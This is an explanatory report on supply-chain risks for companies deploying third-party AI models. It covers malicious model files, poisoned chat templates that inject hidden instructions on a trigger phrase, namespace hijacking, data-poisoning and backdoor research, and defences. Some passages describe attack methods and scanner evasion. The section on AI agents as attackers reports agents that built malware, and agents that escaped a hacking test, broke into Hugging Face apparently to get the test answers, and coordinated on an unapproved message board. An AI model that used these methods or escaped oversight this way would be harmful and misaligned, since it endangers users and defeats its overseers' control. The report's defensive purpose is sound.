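# Building dependable systems on third-party AI models that cannot be verified

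## What does a deployer of someone else's model not know?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence build on models that someone else trained. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts using huge amounts of text until the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Few companies can afford to do this, so most add their own instructions and software to a finished model to make a product or an internal tool. A company that does so is a deployer. It can use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run on a suitable computer, or a hosted model, which runs on another party's computers and which the deployer can reach only by sending requests.

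In both cases the deployer relies on work that it did not watch and cannot reconstruct. The files may contain code that attacks the computer. Someone may have added examples to the training data to teach the model something its makers did not intend (data poisoning). The model may have a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a phrase or a date. Engineers faced a milder form of this problem long before language models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, compare the deployer's problem to the use of "software of uncertain pedigree" in cars and other critical machines. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read a model's weights line by line, as an engineer can read an unfamiliar program.

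### The parts of an invoice assistant

A company might use an AI assistant to process the invoices that suppliers email as PDF files. The assistant reads each invoice, picks out the supplier, bank account, amount and due date, and prepares a payment in the banking software for a clerk to approve. The company writes the instructions and the connection to the bank, but nearly everything else comes from people it doesn't know.

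The chain begins with training data: web pages, books, licensed collections and text written by other models. A developer trains a base model on this data. Another party may train that model further on new data, such as several thousand invoices, to produce a fine-tune. Training an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the larger model's behaviour, costs less. Quantisation then stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The model comes with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text the model reads. Loading software, mostly open-source libraries, reads these files into memory and runs them. The host is whoever operates the computer.

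| Part | Usual maker | What the deployer sees of an open-weight model | What the deployer sees of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The base model's developer, from many outside sources | A description, sometimes the data | A description at most |
| Base model | An AI company, sometimes a university or non-profit | All the weights | A name, and the answers |
| Fine-tune | A company, a hobbyist or the deployer | The weights, and the new data if the maker publishes it | What the supplier announces |
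| Adapter | A company, a hobbyist or the deployer | The file | Usually nothing |
| Quantised file | Groups that repackage models | The file, and the recipe if its maker gives one | Usually nothing |
| Chat template | The developer, or whoever repackaged the model | The full text | Usually nothing |
| Loading software | Open-source projects | The source code | Usually nothing |
| Host | The deployer or a cloud company | Its own machines, or rented ones | An address and a contract |

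Even with open-weight models, a deployer first has to find out which parts its system has. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, tried to do this for 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Only 2,008 of the applications named their models. The researchers followed fine-tuning links upstream and downstream from those models and found 109,211 models in all. They also found that 42.8% of models relied on other models. Software libraries were easy to trace because a standard file lists them, but only 308 applications directly mentioned their datasets. The team collected 1,229 known risk issues for libraries and 18 for datasets. Public databases record flaws in libraries, but the team had to search user discussions for flaws in datasets, so the lower count does not mean that datasets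 are safer.

A deployer may also not know who has modified its model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's download history and found a new layer of middlemen who convert other people's models into smaller or more convenient formats. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. So a company that believes it is using a famous laboratory's model may be running a volunteer's conversion of it. Hugging Face had no single field to show whether a model is quantised, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to infer it from names and tags. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models, found that model cards, the pages that describe a model, tend to be shorter and more formulaic for fine-tuned models than for their parents.

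Deployers know least about a model's training data. Longpre and colleagues report that models with disclosed and available training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Commercial developers are no more forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the index changed its questions and its list of companies. Training data was among the most opaque topics. Companies that release a model's weights may still disclose little else. IBM scored 95, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential makers of open-weight models, averaged 30.

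Security researchers call access to a model's weights white-box access, and access to only its inputs and outputs black-box access. White-box access lets a deployer run many more tests, but it does not amount to understanding the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons why inspecting weights differs from reviewing code: there may be no known clean version to compare against, and there is no generally valid method for predicting the model's behavior from a suspicious pattern in its weights.

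### Identity, behaviour and stability

The deployer's ignorance has three parts, and a remedy for one of them can leave the others untouched.

A deployer may not know the model's identity, meaning whether it is the model the supplier claims it is. For a downloaded file, the answer depends on provenance, the record of who made the file, from what, and how. The supplier of a hosted model may answer some or all requests with a different model from the one it advertises, which is called model substitution.

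Deployers do not know how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, and proof of the model's identity does not tell them. If the original developer trained a backdoor into the model, a perfect record of its origin will correctly show that the deployer received the developer's genuine model, but that model will still contain the backdoor.

Stability means that the model stays the same. A file on the deployer's own disk does not change until someone replaces it, although the libraries around it may. A hosted model can change overnight, and last month's tests then apply to a model the company no longer uses. An unchanged file can still start to behave differently when it receives new inputs. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that begins to steal credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year, although its file has not changed. This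 is a problem of behaviour, and freezing the file does not prevent it.

### How much a clean test proves

The obvious response is to test. Suppose the company runs the assistant on a batch of old invoices and every payment comes out right. If the assistant gets a fraction *p* of invoices wrong, the chance of a correct result on one invoice is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* correct results in a row, on independent invoices, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention the tester rules out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

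n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster in some new procedure and were tempted to think it safe.

The rule is encouraging for everyday errors. Processing 299 invoices without an error is enough to support an error rate below one in a hundred, and 2,995 are enough for one in a thousand. Kaur (2026) gives these figures in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and argues, rightly, that critics who call safety tests worthless go too far. Rare failures require far more tests. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Passing a common set of 520 harmful prompts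 without a failure supports only a rate below 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand times would pass that set 59% of the time.

The hard part of testing a model on 3 million invoices is establishing the correct payment for each one. If a clerk needs one minute per invoice, this takes 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 working years. Three million is also a minimum, since any failure during the test raises the number of invoices required. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the same formula to object detection in vehicles, calls the resulting number necessary but not sufficient.

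The tests must also be independent, and invoices rarely are. If 400 suppliers each contribute 25 invoices with the same layout, a model that reads one of a supplier's invoices correctly will probably read the other 24 correctly too. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 10,000 invoices are equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, but positive correlation does reduce the effective number of tests.

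A harder problem is that the calculation assumes the company draws its test invoices at random from the population the assistant will process in use. A clean result on last year's domestic invoices puts no bound on the error rate for handwritten ones from a new foreign supplier. Bloomfield and Rushby add that each result must be judged correctly and that the future must resemble the past. They consider these conditions demanding even for a target of one failure in a thousand.

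Better statistics can relax some of this. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider the realistic case in which the tester does find failures and fixes them or plans for them. Their method keeps a running upper limit on the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to an unrecorded species. The tester can check the limit after every test and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee, which helps a deployer with a limited budget. The guarantee still applies only to a stated population of inputs. The method can correct for a test sample that differs from real use in a known way, but not for an unknown difference.

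Aviation faces far stricter targets and meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Without other information, *n* failure-free hours give only about an even chance of another *n*. Aircraft makers also examine the design in detail, which gives them strong confidence that it contains few faults or none. With that confidence, *n* failure-free hours can support a prediction for ten times as many. A deployer cannot make this argument for a model whose inner workings nobody understands, so Bloomfield and Rushby prefer what they call the dependability perspective, which means trusting the model as little as possible and guarding it with simpler parts.

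### Why chance does not find a trigger

A backdoor is harder to find by testing than the accidental failures described so far, because an attacker picks the trigger so that ordinary inputs will not contain it. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10²⁰ possible sequences. A tester who tried them at random would need about 3 × 10²⁰ attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. At a million attempts per second, that takes more than nine million years. Testing on real invoices is no better, because the attacker can choose five words that never occur together on one. The fraudster can set off the backdoor in a single attempt by writing the phrase on his own invoice and sending it in. An error rate measured on honest invoices therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the backdoor will fire.

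Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, generalizes the argument. Let ε be the probability that a test input contains the trigger, δ the probability that an input in real use does, and *L* the extra harm that the trigger causes. The safe and unsafe models give identical outputs unless the input contains the trigger. Any estimate of the risk from *m* random tests then has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. If ε is one in ten billion, a million tests reduce this minimum error by only 0.01%. The date trigger in *SilentCall* is the extreme case, because no realistic test contains it before the chosen year and every request contains it afterwards.

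The proof assumes a backdoor that never activates without its trigger, but real ones often do occasionally. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), models with a one-word trigger misfired on about 1% of ordinary queries, and models with a five-word trigger on 0.1%. About 3,000 ordinary requests would probably expose even a backdoor with a five-word trigger, if the tester records what the model does as well as what it replies. Such tests are worth running but can't be relied on, because an attacker can run them too and release only a model that passes. Of the six backdoored models that Pallakonda and colleagues made, one never misfired in 1,000 untriggered requests. By the rule of three, its true misfire rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

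### The model and the system around it

All these calculations apply only to what the company tests, and companies often test, or read about, the model alone. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that this reveals little about the finished product. Their example is a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside supplier's classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis, and a language model, now supplied with a crisis plan, writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up filing a formal report about a moment of stress, even though each part did roughly what its maker intended.

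They attribute the difficulty to three properties of such systems. The parts interact, so an effect may come from a combination of parts rather than any single one. Each organisation sees only the parts it manages, and using an open-weight model does not solve this, because the software around it may be closed. The parts in use can also change from one request to the next, especially when an agent picks its own tools. In the invoice assistant, the program that extracts text from the PDF might drop a decimal point, and even a model with excellent scores would then prepare a payment a hundred times too large.

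The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how often such effects cause harm, but older engineering experience makes them plausible. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified. They cite several nuclear accidents and airplane crashes as examples.

The company should test the whole assistant, from the emailed PDF to the prepared payment, to estimate its error rate. But such a test, as Neumann and Singh note, may show that something went wrong without showing why, and it can miss parts that become active only under certain conditions. Its result also applies only to one combination of model, template, libraries and host. When any of them changes, the company cannot tell from the old result whether the new combination is as good, and with a hosted model it may not know that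 anything has changed.

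## How can a model file attack the computer that loads it?

All the tests in the previous section need a running model, but a malicious file can cause harm earlier, while the loading software is still reading it into memory. Code hidden in a model file could steal the banking software login stored on the invoice assistant's computer before the assistant reads its first invoice. Other malicious files make the model print a command, or insert one into an agent's instructions, and the attack works only if the user or the agent runs it.

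### Pickle files

For years most people saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of writing objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and one kind of instruction calls a Python function by name. Ordinary model files use this instruction to call harmless functions that assemble arrays of numbers, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs system commands. The command runs when someone loads the file, with that person's permissions. The model may then work normally.

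The software security company JFrog (2025) lists formats from PyTorch, Joblib, NumPy and Dill as pickle-based. TensorFlow models can also carry Python code, in a component called a Lambda layer. Depending on the model, that code runs when the model is loaded or when it makes a prediction.

### Python programs in the repository

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, called a repository, which sometimes includes Python programs. Developers add these programs when the standard libraries don't yet support a new kind of model. A configuration file specifies which program builds the model, and the library downloads and runs that program if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Loading the model then runs a stranger's program, even if the weights are stored in a safe format.

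The setting helps only if the library enforces it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws that Zafran Security found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. In each case, the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. If the user named no custom program, the loader looked for a file called None.py, after Python's word for "nothing". The check did not flag that file, so an attacker only had to put one in the repository.

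Another flaw let an attacker change the configuration file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the load. This worked only on a user's first download, but the owner of a popular repository could change the file briefly, change it back, and expect the timing to work on at least one user. A third group of flaws included one that skipped the check for a copy on the user's own disk. Hugging Face fixed the library on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to the moment of loading. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models.

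### Poisoned chat templates

Most chat templates are programs in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. A template can attack the computer directly if the loading software gives it access to all of Python, as llama-cpp-python did until a fix in 2024. Running templates in a restricted environment, or sandbox, prevents this.

A sandbox doesn't protect against a chat template that only adds text to the conversation. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built such templates in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* without changing the model's weights. Their template produces the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the top of the conversation, above the deployer's instructions, and the user never sees it. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have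 hundreds.

They tested this on 18 models from seven families. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase "please answer precisely", the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The phrase alone, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when his father had wanted him to become a priest. They repeated the test with three of the models on four programs for running them. The choice of program changed the success rate by less than five points on average, because all four apply the template before passing any text to the model.

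Agents do more damage than chatbots because they can act. In one demonstration, a shopping agent reached a checkout page, where the words "Card Number" and "CVV" triggered the template. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's full card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In larger tests on a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time against two models and 19% against a third. The third model did not detect the attack, but it often kept to the user's task or reached its token limit before it finished reasoning.

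Defences against prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions inside a document or web page, helped little. Most of them mark or filter outside material, but the template's instruction reaches the model as if the deployer had written it. One defence cut the attack's success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. The invoice assistant would be just as vulnerable if its software put the invoice text, including the trigger, in the user's message.

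*BadTemplate* (2026) uses much the same method against models that sort text into categories, also without training. An attacker therefore needs almost no computing power, only an account on a site where people download models.

### Data after the last tensor

GGUF, the most common format for quantised models, packs everything into one file in this order: a header, a table of descriptive data that includes the chat template, a list of the model's tensors (its arrays of numbers), and the tensors themselves. The loading software uses the list to find each tensor and ignores anything after the last one. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that real attackers stored a complete Windows program there. The program does not change the model's answers, and it does nothing unless the attacker also has a way to extract and start it.

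### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face promotes a format called safetensors as the replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains a description of each array followed by the numbers, with no instructions for the computer to run. Düzgün explains that the loader also rejects a file if its arrays do not fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program. But the format covers only the weights, and a model needs other files too.

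| Route | When it takes effect | Does safetensors close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | On loading | Yes |
| Python programs in the repository | On loading, if a setting or a flaw lets them run | No |
| Chat template | On any request, or only on those with a trigger | No, the template is in a separate file |
| Data after the last tensor | When a person or program extracts it | Yes |
| Script that the user starts by hand | When the user runs it | No |

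Using a safetensors file also requires trusting whoever made it. Hugging Face once ran an automatic service that converted pickle files to safetensors and offered the results to model owners. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer showed an attacker could impersonate this service and replace other people's models. The replacement files might be safe to open but contain different weights.

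### How people come to download a malicious file

All of these methods depend on someone choosing the wrong file, and the simplest way to make that happen is to copy a famous release. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face, imitating an OpenAI model of the same name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that its description was almost word for word OpenAI's. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, so the attackers did not need a flaw in any model format. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

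The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first and last name with three digits. Nobody has published a count of victims, and the number of downloads is not a reliable substitute. The episode shows that an attacker can fake a high download count, which many people take as a sign of safety.

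A program can request a model by its correct name and still receive the wrong file. Programs usually fetch a model by its publisher and title, in the form Author/ModelName. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how anyone can register a publisher's name after the account disappears and upload a different model under the old title. If the original owner had moved the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects old requests there, but SC Media reports that the redirect stops once someone else registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title. A program that has worked for years then fetches the attacker's model without an error message.

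Unit 42 re-registered some abandoned names to show this was possible, and found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. According to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, the researchers gained access to the underlying cloud infrastructure, and thousands of open-source projects remain vulnerable. Buying a model through a large cloud company does not remove the problem if the company's catalogue takes the model from the same source.

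Attackers also choose models that people cannot easily get from a reputable source, such as "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the safety training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026. All five malicious models that Düzgün found had such labels.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

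On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts, or about one per 650,000 repositories. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000.

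An account called Mir2k had published two of the five. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. The two real models, uploaded on 22 and 24 November, had a Windows program after the last tensor, but their chat templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced both templates so that the models began every answer with a command. If a user pasted the command into Windows, it would unpack the hidden program and start it. The first version of the command looked for the model file in one fixed folder, and a second version, the same day, searched all the user's folders. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes, take webcam pictures and mine cryptocurrency.

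An account called timdedid published the other three, which were identical. When the common phrase "What is" appeared, their template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Nobody has recovered the program that the script was meant to deliver.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement, as Düzgün's text partly concedes, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading one of these files does no harm by itself. The command runs only if the user pastes it or has given an agent permission to run commands. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would launch it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available on Ollama, another site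 for sharing models, with 173 downloads.

### Why another company counted 352,000 problems

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives a far more alarming picture of the same site. By 1 April 2025, the security company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. If each model is one repository, about 3.7% of the repositories had such issues.

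Part of the gap arises because the larger figure counts issues, and each affected model had about seven. Most of it comes from what the two scans looked for. Protect AI flags any file that can run code, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless, while Düzgün counted only models that were clearly part of an attack. The scans also differed in coverage. Protect AI's scanner examines pickle, TensorFlow and several other formats, whereas Düzgün concentrated on chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files.

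JFrog examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. Many came from a single common Python function that can be dangerous but usually isn't. More than 28,000 models had the milder label "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had a reason to find fault, but one of its examples is hard to dispute. Scanners had flagged a harmless test file that was named to indicate that any detection was a false positive.

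If the 96% applied to all 51,700 models, about 2,000 would remain. This estimate is rough, because JFrog's figure covers only pickle files and the remainder would include researchers' demonstrations, such as a model that just opens the Windows calculator. Protect AI's number is best read as a count of models that deserve a closer look, and Düzgün's as a minimum for one type of attack on one day.

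A one-day scan also misses whatever the site has already removed, such as the false OpenAI repository. A scan of models doesn't cover everything else on the site, either. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web applications) that advertised fake cheats for computer games. At least one of the installers for these cheats contained a program that steals data.

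A deployer's risk depends more on how it chooses its models than on the average rate. A company that takes a well-known model from the developer's own account runs a much smaller risk than one that searches for an uncensored version and takes the first result.

### AI agents as attackers

In November 2026 JFrog found malicious models that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The agent, ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was directed by someone JFrog could not identify. On 24 November it published what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama model. The repository contained Python programs that would run if a user switched on `trust_remote_code`, pickle files containing the same code, and a chat template designed to escape its sandbox.

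Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's passwords. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case shows more about how little effort an attack takes than about the agent's skill. An agent can try several routes in an afternoon and can easily publish under a new name.

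A more serious attack in July 2026 reached Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset. When the site's software processed the dataset, it ran the attacker's code through a program that came with the dataset and a template in its configuration file. The attacker then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Anyone who loads a model is exposed to closely related methods of attack.

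The attacker was a group of AI agents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). According to HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the test answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack for several days on an unapproved message board.

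Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, and verified that its own published software was clean. If the agents had altered a popular model, its users would have had little reason for suspicion, because the name, publisher and web address would all have been correct.

### What a deployer can do

The easiest precaution is to avoid formats that can run code. A company should prefer safetensors, and if it must open a PyTorch file, it should use PyTorch 2.6 or later, which by default blocks arbitrary code in a pickle. It should leave `trust_remote_code` off unless somebody has read the code that the setting would allow to run.

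Next, the company should pin the revision by requesting one exact version of a repository by its identifier. A new owner of the name then cannot substitute another model, and later changes to a template have no effect. A company that had pinned a Mir2k model on 25 November would have kept a harmless template, along with a trojan that nothing would launch. Keeping a private copy also protects against the original disappearing. Neither step helps if the version the company chose was already malicious, and pinning one repository does not pin others that it fetches. JFrog found a model with a "safe" label that downloaded a second, malicious model as it loaded.

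Because any check may fail, the company should first load the file on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing, such as bank logins or cloud passwords, and has no open connection to the internet. In normal use, the computer may need to download from Hugging Face but rarely needs to upload. Blocking uploads would have stopped ARTEX's code, which sent the stolen data to a Hugging Face repository. Isolation works even against methods nobody has seen before, but it does not protect against a poisoned template, because the template acts through the model's answers, which have to leave the machine.

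Scanners catch careless attackers and copies of known attacks, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a model file is safe. Hugging Face runs its own pickle scanner and several from other companies. Attackers have evaded such tools by compressing a file in an unusual way (The Next Web, 2026) or by keeping the harmful part elsewhere until the model loads. Hidden data in a GGUF file can escape a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes, and compression removes the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded their poisoned models, Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning because none examined what a template does.

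Templates are easier to check than weights because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one that the original developer published, but they worry that this would produce too many false alarms, since many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. False alarms are an obstacle for a site with 3,130 different templates, but much less of one for a company with a single model, where an engineer can read every difference. The researchers also suggest searching automatically for templates that test the user's words and then insert an instruction, though they admit that an attacker could encode the trigger or scatter the logic to avoid detection. The company can avoid relying on either check by telling its loading software to ignore the supplied template and use one that it has reviewed.

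Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, reads a GGUF file without running anything in it and writes a new one without the suspicious template or the hidden data. The weights don't change, so any backdoor in them remains.

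## How do hidden behaviours get into a model's weights?

A model's weights can produce harmful behaviour even though they contain no code. The behaviour usually comes from training. A training program gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to make the actual token more likely. It does this with any text it receives, including text that an attacker wrote.

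Suppose an attacker wants the invoice assistant to pay him whenever an invoice contains a certain reference number. He adds training examples that pair this number with his own bank account. Training then tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

L = Σ(clean) −ln p(y | x) + Σ(poisoned) −ln p(y′ | x + t)

Here *x* is an invoice, *y* the correct payment, *t* the trigger, *y′* the payment the attacker wants, and *p* the probability the model assigns to an answer. No clean example contains *t*, so the two parts of the sum never require different answers to the same input, and a large model can fit both. It learns to pay the supplier unless the trigger is present, in which case it pays the attacker.

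For the same reason, ordinary performance barely changes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared a backdoored model with the original on eight standard tests, and the scores differed by at most one percentage point.

### 250 poisoned documents

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that to plant a hidden behaviour, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) and learned from between 6 and 260 billion tokens.

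Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

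The formula above suggests a reason. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and not very useful to an attacker. The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger. They also didn't check whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

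### From gibberish to running commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a far more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, and so does not have to decide in advance what the attack will do.

Researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on a computer at that company, so the attacker would not have to insert it. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair,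 and looked much less suspicious than documents showing an agent acting on the trigger.

A test prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. By this measure, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string worked on only 10.5% even for the largest. The 92.7% figure could reflect a rate of about 8% per attempt, which is still dangerous because a working agent may meet the trigger many times a day. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

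The attack needed 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents used for the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes with the largest model at a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. A small amount of text can therefore plant a harmful behaviour, but probably not a reliable one. It is uncertain whether an attacker could place 100 million tokens, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27% of a common training set, which would be more than enough.

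### Poisoned fine-tunes and adapters

An attacker can fine-tune a good open-weight model on his own examples and upload the result, so he doesn't have to get anything past a developer.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed how cheaply an open-weight model can be poisoned. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the attack cost under $100 and took about an hour. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), ten malicious training examples were enough to make a model execute remote code.

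Ten is a low number compared with what Souly and colleagues found when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results for *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000, so adding clean data again offers little protection. With ten examples in 1,000, it gives only 19%. But an attacker who runs the training can also choose its settings. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Ten examples could therefore plausibly be enough for an attacker who controls the training,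 but probably not for one who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment, closer to the invoice assistant. Its author needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor to make a coding model insert a malicious script into web pages. A version for detecting fraud classified all emails from the author's own web domain as safe, even malicious ones. A fraudster could do the same to an invoice model, using his company's name as the trigger, and no clerk would find that name odd on an invoice.

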